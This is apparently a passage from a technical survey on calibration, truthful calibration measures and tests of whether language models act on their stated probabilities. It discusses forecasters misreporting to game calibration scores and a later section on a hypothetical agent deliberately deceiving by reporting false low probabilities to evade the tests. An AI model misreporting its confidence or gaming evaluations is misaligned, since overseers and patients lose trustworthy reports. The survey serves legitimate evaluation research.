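A forecaster can be badly calibrated without making any user worse off than the base rate would. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a forecaster that always reports the frequency so far. Suppose the first 100 patients are ill and the next 100 are healthy. The forecasts stay at 100% for the ill patients, then fall gradually toward 50%. They average about 69% for the healthy patients, so the ECE over all 200 patients is about 0.35.

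A doctor with a threshold of 80% loses 0.2 for a missed case and 0.8 for a false alarm. This doctor stops diagnosing after about 25 healthy patients, and the 25 false alarms add up to a loss of 20. If the doctor acted on the base rate of 50% instead, they would clear everyone and miss 100 cases, which also adds up to a loss of 20. The two losses are also equal for every other threshold.

However, the base rate is an easy benchmark to meet. In hindsight, nearly all of these forecasts below 100% were for patients who turned out to be healthy, so anyone who noticed this pattern could have used the forecasts to make almost perfect decisions. Kleinberg and colleagues also consider swap regret, which compares a user's actions with the best rule for replacing each action with another. They prove that any substantially miscalibrated set of forecasts leaves some user with substantial swap regret.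 They consider this benchmark more important when the outcome depends on someone reacting to the user, as in a game, than when it depends on something like the weather.

U-calibration is best used as a minimum requirement for the diagnostic agent. An agent that always forecasts the base rate has a U-calibration error of zero, so a low error does not show that the agent knows anything about individual patients.

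### How fast the errors can shrink

U-calibration is also easier to achieve than calibration when nothing is known about the sequence of outcomes. Suppose a forecaster makes T forecasts and learns the outcome after each one. Kleinberg and colleagues cite methods whose total calibration error grows no faster than T^(2/3), and a proof that no method can guarantee growth slower than T^0.528. The U-calibration error of their method grows only like √T, the same rate possible for a single user with a known utility. Over a million forecasts, ignoring constant factors, T^(2/3) means an error of 0.01 per forecast and √T means 0.001.

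The method draws each forecast at random, usually from near the frequency so far. The randomness is necessary because the event could otherwise occur exactly when the forecast was below 50%. The result extends to events with K possible outcomes, where the rate is K√T. There, it limits each user's expected regret, but not the expected regret of whichever user turns out worst off.

### What carries over to every proper score

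Foster and Hart show that calibration results obtained with the Brier score still hold under other bounded proper scores, because the calibration part of any such score is at most a constant times the square root of the Brier score's calibration part. In the 49% example, the Brier part is 0.0004 and its square root is 0.02, which equals the loss of the doctor with a threshold of 50%. For scores that change smoothly with the forecast, the calibration part is at most a constant times the Brier part, so small errors cause less loss.

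They also prove that a user's calibration part equals the user's regret compared with the best rule for choosing an action from each forecast. This regret disappears in the long run for every user with a bounded utility if and only if the forecaster is calibrated under every bounded proper score. The forecaster that reported the frequency so far would fail this test, because its users could have made much better decisions from the same forecasts.

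Refinement does not carry over in the same way. Suppose two perfectly calibrated forecasters assess the same ten patients. The first reports 20% for five patients and 80% for the other five. The second reports 50% for six, 0% for two and 100% for two.

| Measure | 20% or 80% | 0%, 50% or 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Total Brier loss | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| Loss of a user who loses 1 for either error | 2 | 3 |
| Loss of a user who loses 9 for a missed case and 1 for a false alarm | 5 | 3 |

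The second forecaster is better for the cautious user with a threshold of 10%, who can safely clear two patients. The first is better for the user with a threshold of 50%, so no single score can rank the forecasters correctly for both users.

Foster and Hart use the same ten forecasts to study "calibeating", which means achieving a total score at least as good as the refinement part of another forecaster's score. Anyone who calibeats the diagnostic agent gets the benefit of recalibrating it and keeps its ability to separate patients. In their example, the second forecaster calibeats the first under the Brier score but not under the spherical score, another common proper score.

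A simple way to calibeat the agent is to forecast the frequency of illness among earlier patients to whom it gave the same probability. Foster and Hart prove that this works in the long run under every smooth proper score, but it can fail for a user with a single threshold. Suppose the agent gives everyone the same probability, and healthy and ill patients alternate. The frequency so far is 50% before each healthy patient and lower before each ill one. A doctor who diagnoses at 50% or above will be wrong every time, whereas always taking the same action would be wrong only half the time.

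Foster and Hart also give a randomised method that works for every bounded proper score. It groups patients by both the agent's forecast and the new one, so the new forecasts are calibrated among patients who received the same forecast from the agent. Every user's average utility then increases by at least the regret they had when following the agent, up to a small error.

### When calibration measures reward misreporting

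A forecaster can sometimes lower its ECE by misreporting. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example, adapted here to groups of three patients. In each group, the first patient is equally likely to be ill or healthy, the second is always healthy and the third is always ill. The forecaster knows this and learns each outcome before making the next forecast.

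An honest forecaster reports 50%, 0% and 100%. Over 100 groups, the number of first patients who are ill will typically differ from 50 by about 4, so the forecaster has a small ECE through bad luck. A strategic forecaster also begins with 50%, but then corrects for the outcome:

1. If the first patient is ill, it reports 50% for the second patient, whom it knows to be healthy.
2. If the first patient is healthy, it reports 50% for the third patient, whom it knows to be ill.
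3. It reports the remaining patient honestly.

Every group then contains two forecasts of 50%, one for an ill patient and one for a healthy patient, so the ECE is exactly zero. The trick does show up in the average Brier loss, which doubles from 0.083 to 0.167.

Misreporting can also lower the ECE when the forecaster submits all the forecasts at once. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) proves that replacing every forecast with the average of all the forecasts never increases the ECE or several related measures.

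For example, suppose the agent honestly gives ten patients a probability of 20% and another ten a probability of 80%. Its expected ECE is about 0.097 from chance alone. If it instead reports 50% for all twenty, the doctor can no longer use the reports to tell the two groups apart, yet the expected ECE falls to about 0.069 because chance errors in the two groups partly cancel.

The advantage shrinks as the groups get larger, but never disappears if the agent gives every patient a slightly different probability. With probabilities close to 50% and one patient in each group, an honest agent has an unbinned ECE of about 0.5, but could reduce it almost to zero by rounding every report to 50%.

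Haghtalab and colleagues call a measure truthful if honest forecasts achieve the lowest expected error, or come close to it. The table shows the worst cases they found for the total error over T forecasts.

| Measure | Honest forecaster | Strategic forecaster, same events |
|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error | Proportional to T | 0 |
| Smooth calibration error | Proportional to √T | 0 |
| U-calibration error | Proportional to √T | Below a fixed limit |
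| Subsampled smooth calibration error | At most a constant multiple of the lowest possible | Lowest possible |
| Proper scores | Lowest possible | Lowest possible |

Smooth calibration error avoids bins by treating nearby forecasts almost alike, but forecasters can still lower it by misreporting. For any sequence of independent events with probabilities not too close to 0 or 1, an honest forecaster's error grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of events, while a strategic forecaster can keep it far smaller.

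Proper scores are perfectly truthful, but they do not measure calibration alone. Somebody who correctly forecasts 50% for every fair coin toss has a Brier loss of 0.25 on every toss. Haghtalab and colleagues therefore propose the subsampled smooth calibration error, which selects each forecast with a probability of one half, calculates the smooth calibration error of the selected forecasts, and averages over all possible selections. A strategic forecaster can no longer reliably cancel an earlier error with a later forecast, because the selection may include only one of the two.

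This measure makes honesty optimal only up to a constant factor, so some misreporting may still improve a forecaster's score. As its title suggests, the 2025 paper on a perfectly truthful measure aims to remove that factor. *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (2025) seeks measures that are truthful and also protect decision makers, since U-calibration is not truthful.

Truthfulness matters most when developers train or select systems by their calibration error, because an untruthful measure can favour less informative forecasts. A truthful measure does not guarantee honesty from a system that has a goal other than a low error. For a fixed record of forecasts, an evaluator can reduce the risk of favouring less informative ones by reporting a proper score alongside the ECE.

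### Confidence traces of multi-step agents

An agent that works in many steps can state a new probability of success after each one. This sequence of probabilities is its confidence trace. A doctor using the agent might take over whenever its confidence falls below 80%, so the probabilities need to be right during the task as well as at the end.

Calibrated confidence in each step of a task does not guarantee calibrated confidence in the whole task. Lin and colleagues give the example of a task with two steps that must both succeed, where each succeeds half the time. A confidence of 50% in each step is perfectly calibrated, and multiplying the two gives 25% for the whole task. But if the same coin toss decides both steps, the true chance is 50% when they succeed together and zero when one succeeds only if the other fails.

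*Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) instead reduces each trace to one number, such as the final confidence, and calculates an ECE or a Brier loss for the whole task. Raghu and colleagues point out that this can reward a misleading trace. If only the final confidence counts, the earlier numbers don't affect the score. If the trace is averaged, an agent can lower its loss by exaggerating. Suppose an agent's honest confidence is 50% after the first step and then either 80% or 20% after the second. The averages are 65% and 35%, and the expected Brier loss is 0.1825. If the agent exaggerates its second report to 100% or 0%, the averages become 75% and 25%, which are closer to the true chances, and the loss falls to 0.1625.

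The Trajectory Proper Score applies a proper score to the confidence at every step and takes a weighted sum. If the evaluator fixes positive weights in advance, a system gets the best expected score only by reporting the true chance of eventual success at every step.

Raghu and colleagues tested this on 201 runs of Tau2-Bench, a set of conversational tasks, using the language model Gemma 4 31B. Nearly all the model's stated confidences were close to 90%, 95% or 100%. They recalibrated these confidences against the outcomes and compared two measures before and after. AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, changed by 0.010, or about 0.3 standard errors. The Trajectory Proper Score, using the logarithmic score, improved by 5.67, or about 43 standard errors.

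AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so it can't detect that all of them are too high. With the original confidences, a doctor who took over whenever confidence fell below 80% would almost never have done so. Common metrics don't all share this weakness, although Raghu, Pandey and Pandey present it as a general one in *Evaluator Failure Modes in Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*. An ECE for whole tasks can detect general overconfidence, but it can't tell an informative trace from a calibrated but uninformative one.

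The improvement is large partly because the logarithmic score very heavily penalises near-certain confidence when the model fails. With the Brier score, the average could not have changed by more than 1. After recalibration, the model's confidences scored only 0.008 better than giving every task the overall success rate, so they contained little information about which tasks it would complete.

Unfinished tasks can distort the results too. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, Raghu and colleagues excluded 192 of 500 runs because the agent's output was malformed. Of the remaining 308 runs, 145 reached the step limit before the outcome was known. The unfinished runs were about three times as long as the completed ones, but the agent's average confidence was almost the same in both groups. The score was −0.816 for the completed runs alone and −0.657 when the unfinished runs were counted as failures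 (higher is better). This improvement depends on assuming that every unfinished run would have failed, so it isn't evidence that the agent forecast better than it had seemed to. The experiments also used only one model and one way of running it.

Lin and colleagues recommend calculating the ECE separately at several points in the task. Suppose an agent states 60% confidence that it will succeed at both an early and a late checkpoint, and succeeds in 70% of the early cases and 50% of an equal number of late ones. Combining them gives a success rate of 60% and an ECE of zero, although the agent is overconfident late in the task, when there may be little time left to correct a mistake. In their experiments with four models and up to 50 steps, Lin and colleagues found that combining checkpoints hid late overconfidence. The models' stated confidence also did not consistently outperform a baseline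 that used only the step number.

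## Testing stated probabilities against decisions

The diagnostic agent's stated probabilities can match how often patients are ill even if its decisions depend on something else. To understand why the agent asks so few questions, a developer needs to know which probabilities it acts on. An evaluator can compare the agent's stated probabilities with its decisions over many patients for evidence of whether it acts on them.

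*Confident at the moment of action* (2026) cites evidence that language models' actions conflict with the confidence they report when asked separately. These conflicts appear when models bet on prediction markets, use tools or face a user who disagrees with them. They are hard to interpret without knowing the model's utility, since a model that states a 60% chance of winning but declines an even bet may be risk-averse. Yamin and colleagues therefore look for conflicts that no utility could explain.

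The earlier proof that any belief can fit an agent's choices does not rule this out, because that proof lets us choose a new utility to suit each belief, while Yamin and colleagues require a single utility to fit every patient. They also use the patients' true conditions, which the agent never sees.

### Agents that choose with some randomness

A language model may make different decisions when it sees the same patient twice, so a realistic test has to allow for some randomness. Yamin and colleagues use a model from economics called perturbed utility maximisation. Let q(a) be the probability that the agent takes action a, and let U(a, p) be the expected utility of that action when the agent's belief is p. The agent chooses the probabilities q to maximize

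Σₐ q(a) × U(a, p) − C(q)

where C is a strictly convex penalty. Without the penalty, the agent would always take the best action. With it, the agent usually takes good actions but sometimes takes worse ones.

For example, C(q) can be the sum of q(a) × log q(a), which is lowest when all actions are equally likely. Suppose the agent can only diagnose or clear the patient, and loses 4 for a missed case and 1 for a false alarm. It then diagnoses 50% of the time when its belief is at the threshold of 0.2, 62% at 0.3, and 92% at 0.7.

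The penalty can also measure how far the agent departs from a default policy. Developers often use such a penalty during training to keep a model close to an earlier version. Other choices of C describe agents whose tastes vary at random or who guard against the worst of several possible utilities.

The utility in this model can depend on the action and on whether the patient is ill, but not on anything else in the patient's record. At least two actions must also differ in how much their utility changes if the patient is ill, because otherwise the agent's belief would not affect which action is best.

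### The sufficiency test

If the stated probability is the agent's belief, it should contain everything the agent knows about the patient's condition that affects its decision. Once we know the stated probability, the action should tell us nothing more about whether the patient is ill. Formally, for every action a and stated probability p,

Pr(a | p, ill) = Pr(a | p, healthy)

Suppose the agent gives 100 patients a 30% probability of illness, and 30 of them are ill. It diagnoses 40 and clears 60.

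| Action | Patients | Ill, if the condition holds | Ill, in a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnose | 40 | 12 | 24 |
| Clear | 60 | 18 | 6 |

In the violation, the agent diagnoses 80% of the ill patients but only 23% of the healthy ones. No utility can explain this if the agent really believes that each patient has a 30% chance of being ill. A given action would then have the same expected utility for all 100 patients, so the agent would diagnose each of them with the same probability. It could still diagnose 40 patients, but only by choosing them at random.

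The agent in this example is perfectly calibrated but fails the test, so calibration does not guarantee a pass. A badly calibrated agent can also pass. If half of the patients in each row of the table were ill, the agent would be wrong about the risk, but its actions would reveal nothing beyond what it reported.

A failure can also help the user. A doctor who knew both the report and the action could replace the 30% with 60% for the patients the agent diagnosed and 10% for those it cleared. This would reduce the average Brier loss from 0.21 to 0.15.

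The condition holds for many agents that do not maximize expected utility. Yamin and colleagues show that it holds for agents that distort probabilities or weigh losses more heavily than gains, as long as the patient's record affects their choices only through their beliefs.

### The monotonicity test

An agent could pass the sufficiency test by ignoring its stated probabilities and acting at random. The monotonicity test therefore checks whether the agent's choices change with those probabilities in a way that some utility could explain.

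For each action, let d(a) = u(a, ill) − u(a, healthy), which is how much more the action is worth when the patient is ill. As the stated probability rises, the agent should shift towards actions with a higher d. Writing q(a | p) for how often the agent takes action a at the stated probability p, the condition is that

D(p) = Σₐ q(a | p) × d(a)

never falls as p rises.

To see why, take two beliefs p and p′, with p′ higher. At p, the agent prefers the mix of actions it chooses there to the mix it would choose at p′, and at p′ it prefers the reverse. If we write these preferences as two inequalities and add them, the penalties C cancel, leaving (p′ − p) × (D(p′) − D(p)) ≥ 0. Since p′ is higher than p, D(p′) is at least as high as D(p). Because C is strictly convex, D(p′) is strictly higher whenever the two mixes differ.

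The frequency of a single action can still rise and then fall. Suppose the agent chooses as follows:

| Stated probability | Clear | Defer | Diagnose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| 40% | 30% | 60% | 10% |
| 80% | 0% | 20% | 80% |

If deferring has a loss of 0.4 whatever the patient's condition, and the other losses are as before, then d is −4 for clearing, 0 for deferring and 1 for diagnosing. D rises from −3.6 to −1.1 and then to 0.8, so the agent passes even though it defers most often when its stated probability is in the middle.

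The evaluator does not know these losses, so it has to check whether any values of d are consistent with the agent's decisions. Suppose another agent can only clear or diagnose, and it diagnoses 20% of patients when it states a 10% probability of illness, 70% at 50%, and 40% at 90%. The increase from 20% to 70% implies that diagnosing is worth more, relative to clearing, when the patient is ill than when the patient is healthy, but the decrease from 70% to 40% implies the opposite. No utility satisfies both requirements, so this agent fails.

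Yamin and colleagues summarise the result as a margin. They sort the stated probabilities into five groups of equal size and scale d to run from 0 to 1. They then search for the values of d that make the smallest increase in D between neighbouring groups as large as possible. Applied directly to the two examples, this method gives a margin of 0.43 for the agent that sometimes defers and −0.3 for the agent that fails.

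With more than two states, such as several possible diseases, beliefs no longer lie on a single line from low to high. The condition then becomes cyclic monotonicity. For any list of beliefs b₁, b₂, …, b_M, followed by a return to b₁, it requires

Σₘ Σₐ q(a | bₘ) × (U(a, bₘ) − U(a, bₘ₊₁)) ≥ 0

Economists have used the same condition to test models of how people play games. *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis* (2016) notes that the condition reduces to ordinary monotonicity when there are only two actions.

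The test is lenient because it allows every utility. An agent that diagnosed fewer patients as its stated probability rose would pass, because it might want to be wrong. An agent that acted at random would not clearly fail either, because D would be the same at every stated probability. The evaluator should therefore look for a positive margin, which shows that the agent's choices change with its reports.

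### Why these two tests are enough

Yamin and colleagues prove that an agent that passes both tests is indistinguishable from some perturbed utility maximizer whose belief is the stated probability. We can see why in the case of two actions. With the losses above, the expected gain from diagnosing instead of clearing is 5p − 1. If the agent diagnoses with probability s, its best choice of s is where the slope of the penalty, C′(s), equals this gain. If we observe that s rises with p, the slope must rise with s, because the gain also rises with p. A penalty whose slope rises with s is convex, so we can always construct a convex penalty that produces the observed choices.

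Under the sufficiency condition, once we know the stated probability, also knowing the action doesn't help us predict the patient's true condition. We can therefore treat each action as a random draw with the frequencies observed at that stated probability. The constructed agent then reproduces the whole pattern of stated probabilities, actions and true conditions.

With more actions or states, a theorem by R. Tyrrell Rockafellar guarantees that a suitable penalty exists whenever the choices are cyclically monotone. The constructed penalty may have straight stretches, so it need not be strictly convex. *Nontransitive Preferences and Stochastic Rationalizability* (2023) uses the same theorem to determine when choices that seem inconsistent can come from a perturbed utility maximizer.

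Therefore, no other analysis of the same data could show that the agent's belief differs from its report. To show this, the evaluator would need to know something about the utility, consider a narrower class of agents, or collect other kinds of data. Yamin and colleagues accept that passing the test is closer to failing to disprove the report than to proving that the agent believes it.

### Results for four language models

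Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5 (with minimal and high reasoning effort), DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four diagnostic tasks. The data came from heart records, a US telephone survey that covered diabetes, and two probability models built by a paediatric expert for fever and infant crying. Each task had 200 cases, each repeated five times.

The models gave a probability in one conversation and a decision in another, so that neither answer could influence the other. For the decision, they stated whether they could decide on a diagnosis and which one they would give if they had to. The prompt did not mention the consequences of errors.

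All 16 combinations of model and task failed the sufficiency test. The test used conditional mutual information, which is zero if the action and the true condition are unrelated once we know the stated probability. The estimates ranged from 0.02 to 0.42, and every 95% confidence interval was above zero.

To measure how much the reports left out, Yamin and colleagues trained a standard prediction method, a random forest, to predict the true condition. They compared its squared error when it used only the stated probability with its squared error when it also used the action. The table shows the reduction in error, followed by the margin in the monotonicity test.

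| Model | Heart disease | Infant crying | Fever | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal | 18%, 0.10 | 6%, 0.05 | 0%, 0.05 | 0%, 0.00 |
| GPT-5, high | 10%, 0.06 | 7%, 0.06 | 2%, 0.10 | 1%, 0.03 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22%, 0.19 | −3%, 0.10 | 2%, 0.15 | 0%, 0.01 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15%, 0.04 | 11%, 0.27 | 5%, −0.01 | 30%, 0.00 |

Adding the action reduced the error by about 5% on average for GPT-5 with high reasoning effort and 15% for Llama. The reduction was clearly above zero in only eight of the 16 combinations, and the predictions got worse for DeepSeek on infant crying. This comparison shows practical importance better than the failures in all 16 combinations do. It also guards against one source of false confidence, because no case had repetitions in both the training and test data.

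The models did better on the monotonicity test. The margin was clearly positive in nine combinations, and in six others the confidence interval included zero. Llama narrowly failed on the fever task. On the crying task, it had the largest margin but also the highest conditional mutual information. This shows that an agent's choices can follow its stated probabilities closely and still contain much information that those probabilities don't.

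### Why recalibration did not help

Yamin and colleagues also tried correcting the stated probabilities with isotonic regression, which fits them to the observed outcomes without changing their order. All 16 combinations still failed the sufficiency test, and the estimated conditional mutual information increased in 15 of them.

A correction of this kind cannot add missing information. If it changes every 30% to 40% and gives no other patients 40%, the same patients remain grouped together, and the agent's actions reveal as much about them as before. Isotonic regression can even remove information, because it often gives different reports the same corrected value. For example, an agent that clears everyone it gives 20% and diagnoses everyone it gives 40% passes the sufficiency test if those probabilities are correct. If a correction replaces both numbers with 30%, the agent fails, because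 its actions now reveal which patients had the higher risk.

A good calibration score after correction therefore does not show the developer that the diagnostic agent acts on the corrected numbers.

### When the question changes the probability

An agent's belief about a patient should not depend on how an evaluator asks for it. Yamin and colleagues asked for each probability again, with a prompt saying that the answer would be scored by squared error. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek, the answers to the two prompts typically differed by 0.07–0.11, about as much as the models' answers varied when the original prompt was repeated. For Llama, the typical difference was 0.22, more than twice the normal variation. The test cannot show which of Llama's two answers is closer to its belief, if either is.

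A model's stated probabilities can also change when the prompt describes the stakes. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) studied six small models from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 families. They averaged five probabilities that each model gave before it saw any payoffs, then asked again in a new conversation that described a decision and its payoffs. The stated probabilities shifted even though the evidence was the same.

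Some of this shift is due to chance, because the models' answers vary anyway. If σ₁ is the spread of the probabilities stated with a decision and σ₂ the spread of those stated without one, the average difference for a perfectly stable model would be about

√(2/π) × √(σ₁² + σ₂²/5)

If both spreads are 0.1, this is about 0.087. An observed difference of 0.15 would then leave an excess of √(0.15² − 0.087²) ≈ 0.12. The formula subtracts squares because the noise is independent of the real shift.

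Training the small models to keep their original probabilities and act on them made them much more coherent. This helps people who rely on the models, but it makes a later test less informative about the original models. A system that has learned to match its decisions to its stated probabilities will pass whether or not those probabilities described its beliefs before training.

A model's stated probabilities should also be consistent with each other. Suppose a model estimates that half of a group of patients smoke, and gives a 60% probability of disease to smokers and 20% to non-smokers. It should then give 40% to a patient from the group whose smoking status it is not given. Yamin and colleagues found that the models usually violated this rule by much more than random forests trained on the true probabilities. No model was consistently best, and a good result on the decision tests did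 not predict a good result on this one. An agent could wrongly give the patient 30% and still base its decisions on that number.

### Inferring one belief from 16 answers

A report can fail the sufficiency test because it is imprecise, even when the agent is trying to report its beliefs. Suppose the agent has beliefs of 10% about some patients and 50% about others, but its stated probabilities vary so much that it sometimes reports 30% for patients in both groups. If its threshold for diagnosis is 20%, it will clear the first group and diagnose the second. Among the patients given 30%, its actions then reveal which belief it holds about each one, which the report does not.

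In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) deal with this problem by treating every answer as an imprecise measurement of the same belief. They ask a model 16 questions about each case and infer the belief as a single number z between 0 and 1. They then test whether z predicts answers they left out of the inference.

The 16 questions ask for:

- a numerical probability, a range that contains it, and a rating from "very unlikely" to "very likely"
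- a simple decision, such as whether to screen a patient
- four decisions with a stated probability threshold
- four decisions with stated costs of errors
- four bets with stated payoffs

In their model, the numerical report varies around z. For a yes-or-no decision, the probability of choosing "yes" is given by

log-odds of "yes" = α + β × log-odds of z

where β is positive, so that "yes" becomes more likely as z rises. Smolin and Wilder estimate α and β separately for each question. The decision threshold is the value of z at which the model chooses "yes" half the time, and β determines how sharply its choices change there. With a threshold of 20% and β = 3, the model would screen 8% of the time when z is 10% and 83% of the time when z is 30%. Because α and β can differ from question to question, the method allows for a different unknown threshold in each decision.

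The study tested nine models on 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, the models decided whether to screen patients for chronic kidney disease. The second was Werewolf, a game in which players try to identify opponents with hidden roles. In the third, the models predicted the results of social science experiments.

For the strongest models, answers to the three probability questions predicted the 13 decisions well, and vice versa. The predictions put 80–95% of pairs of cases in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing, and explained about 60–90% of the variation in the answers. Weaker models were much less predictable, and predictability broadly followed general capability. Replacing z with two numbers, or allowing more flexible curves, did not noticeably improve the predictions.

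### Whether the inferred number is a belief

A number can predict many of an AI system's answers without being a belief about the patient. If the system counted risk factors and answered more cautiously when the count was high, the count would predict its answers too. Smolin and Wilder therefore tested whether the predictions held in new situations. They fitted their model to two of the three ways of describing the stakes (thresholds, costs and bets) and predicted choices under the third. They also fitted it to two domains and predicted choices in the other.

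For the strongest models, the predictions still explained about 60–80% of the variation when both the domain and the description were new. This makes it less plausible that the models were only counting risk factors, because a count would have to behave like a probability in medicine, games and social science for the stated odds to predict the models' choices. For weaker models, the predictions became much less accurate.

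The weaker models also treated equivalent decisions differently. An agent that maximizes its expected score should make the same choice whether it is given a threshold of 20%, penalized four times as much for a missed case as for a false alarm, or offered a bet that wins four points or loses one. Weaker models often needed a higher probability to bet. Smolin and Wilder point out that this could be risk aversion, and that such a model may still have a single belief behind its different thresholds. These differences largely disappeared in the strongest models.

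For the best models, the stated probability alone gave more than 90% of the predictive performance of all the other answers together, which helps an evaluator who can ask only one question. For weaker models, the stated probability was a significantly worse summary.

Smolin and Wilder also ran a version of the sufficiency test using z in place of the stated probability. In highly capable models, decisions added little information about the truth beyond what z contained. However, Smolin and Wilder calculated z from all 16 answers, including the decision they were testing, so z already contained some of that decision's information. Their models and tasks also differed from those of Yamin and colleagues, so we cannot conclude that imprecise reports explain the earlier failures.

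### Beliefs that change during reasoning

Another difficulty is that a model that reasons before it answers may reach different conclusions about the same case when asked for the probability and the decision in separate conversations. Smolin and Wilder tested this with Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 on 30 cases in each domain. For each case, they generated five pieces of reasoning and asked for a probability five times after each one. About half of the variation in a model's probabilities for the same case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning.

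The diagnostic agent could therefore honestly report 30% in one conversation, then reach 60% through reasoning in another and decide based on the 60%. It would seem to know more than it had reported, although both the report and the decision matched its belief at the time.

Asking for both answers in one conversation would create the opposite problem, because the agent could adjust its decision to match the probability it had just given. A better approach is to copy the agent's reasoning into two new conversations, then ask for the probability in one and the decision in the other. When Smolin and Wilder did this, answers based on the same reasoning generally predicted each other better than answers based on different reasoning. The copied reasoning must not contain the probability or the decision, or one answer could still influence the other.

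### What consistent misreporting can hide

An agent can pass both of Yamin and colleagues' tests while misreporting every belief. For example, the agent that valued its reward twice as much when the patient was ill doubled the odds of illness in all its reports, but still ranked the patients by risk in the same order. Each report still corresponds to exactly one belief, so the stated probabilities contain all the information the agent uses, and its choices change with them in the right direction.

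The sufficiency test can detect exaggeration that hides differences relevant to the agent's decisions. The agent that valued sounding sure added 20 percentage points to its belief, up to a maximum of 100%. It would report 100% for two patients it believed were 85% and 95% likely to have the disease. If it diagnosed only when its belief was at least 90%, it would diagnose the second patient but not the first, despite reporting the same probability for both. If its threshold were 20%, it would diagnose both, and the test would not detect the exaggeration.

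The two tests, like a calibration check, can't distinguish an agent that exaggerates from one that is honestly overconfident, because both agents can pass them.

Deliberate deception is even harder to detect. An agent that wants to hide that certain patients are ill could report a 5% probability of illness for them and clear them, just as it does with healthy patients who receive the same report. Its actions then wouldn't reveal what it knows. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that their tests cannot rule out deception by a sufficiently sophisticated agent. The tests are better suited to finding reports that are unintentionally inconsistent with the agent's decisions.

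### Utilities that depend on the patient

The tests can also reject an honest agent if its utility depends on something else in the patient's record. Suppose the agent believes and reports that every patient in a group of children and adults has a 30% chance of illness, but it diagnoses only the children because it considers missed cases in children worse. In fact, 40% of these children and 20% of these adults are ill. Its diagnoses then help predict who is ill, so it fails the sufficiency test.

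Yamin and colleagues exclude such utilities because no agent could fail the tests if they were allowed. If utility could depend on anything in the record, an agent might value whatever action it took for each patient, and any behaviour would be consistent with any belief. They therefore count an agent's knowledge that children are at higher risk as part of its belief, even if that knowledge affects only how much the agent cares about children. This convention is reasonable for predicting behaviour, but a developer cannot use it to decide whether to correct the agent's probabilities or its priorities.

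An evaluator who suspects that age matters can test children and adults separately. In the example, the agent treats all children with a 30% report alike, and all adults with that report alike, so it passes within each group. Splitting patients this way works only for features the evaluator thinks to check, and each additional feature leaves fewer patients in every group.

### What behaviour cannot show about the inside

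An agent that behaves as if it updates and uses beliefs correctly may still work quite differently inside. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, using a task where a model recommends flights to a user and learns the user's preferences from earlier choices. They compared two versions of Gemma 2 9B, one that had learned from the recommendations of an ideal assistant that used Bayes' rule and one that had learned from the users' actual choices.

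They count a model as a Bayesian decision maker only if it behaves like one, represents the right beliefs internally, bases its recommendations on those beliefs, and derives the recommendations from them correctly.

The version that learned from the ideal assistant agreed with it 84% of the time, and the other version 69% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. In both versions, the researchers could read information about the user's preferences from the model's internal activity. They then altered that activity to represent a different user. The first version correctly changed or kept its recommendations with a balanced accuracy of 77%. The second version's balanced accuracy was 52%, which was close to chance.

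The second version therefore represented beliefs that it seemed to hardly use in its recommendations. When the researchers used those beliefs to calculate expected utility explicitly, agreement with the ideal assistant rose by nine percentage points, compared with two for the first version. We should be cautious about the 52%, however, because information about the user was spread across many parts of the model, and a crude alteration might fail even if the model does use that information.

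Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, found a similar separation in gpt-oss-20b as it navigated a small grid with walls. In three failures they describe, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its path and then tried to go that way. They also measured how much value the model lost by not taking the best action for the beliefs they read from its internal activity. This loss fell from 0.47 to 0.27 after the model reasoned, even though the model's location became harder to read from that activity.

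Methods that look inside a model also need assumptions. Okcu and colleagues had to estimate what the model valued from its actions, and their estimates predicted only 45% of the new actions it took after reasoning, compared with 25% for guessing among the four options. Some of the apparent gap between beliefs and actions may come from errors in the estimated values. Behavioural tests avoid this problem and work even when the evaluator can't access a model's internal activity.

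### Models that remain untested

The newest model that Yamin and colleagues tested was GPT-5. Smolin and Wilder tested the newer GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra, along with GLM-5 and several older or smaller models. Neither study tested GPT-6 Astra or any Claude or Gemini model. Both studies used single decisions about a state with two possible values, rather than longer tasks in which an agent can ask questions before it acts.

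Smolin and Wilder's results suggest that newer models will probably be more consistent. If a model is honest, its stated probabilities would then be a better guide to its decisions. But a more capable model would also be better at keeping a false report consistent with its actions, so a good result would be weaker evidence of honesty if the model had a reason to mislead.

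## Stating a utility or estimating one from choices

An evaluator who does not know the diagnostic agent's utility can try to replace it by announcing how many points each outcome earns, or can estimate it from the agent's decisions. Announcing points helps only if the agent acts on them, and the estimate is accurate only if the agent's stated probabilities are close to its beliefs.

### Why most grading rewards guessing

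Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that this helps explain why models confidently state falsehoods. An answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of p, so even a guess at a stranger's birthday, with about a 1 in 365 chance of being right, has a higher expected score than "I don't know." A model that maximizes its expected score will therefore always answer, so its answers don't show how sure it is.

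Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. On these benchmarks, a model that guesses when unsure will outrank an equally knowledgeable model that admits its uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues doubt that a few more tests for false statements could offset this, so they propose changing how the main benchmarks grade answers. Some national exams, such as India's JEE, already penalise wrong answers, and the American SAT used to.

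### The penalty for a wrong answer

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses λ points, and abstaining earns 0. An answer with probability p of being right then has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) × λ

This is positive when p is above λ/(1 + λ). An evaluator who wants models to answer only above a confidence of t can therefore set λ = t/(1 − t), which makes the expected score

(p − t)/(1 − t)

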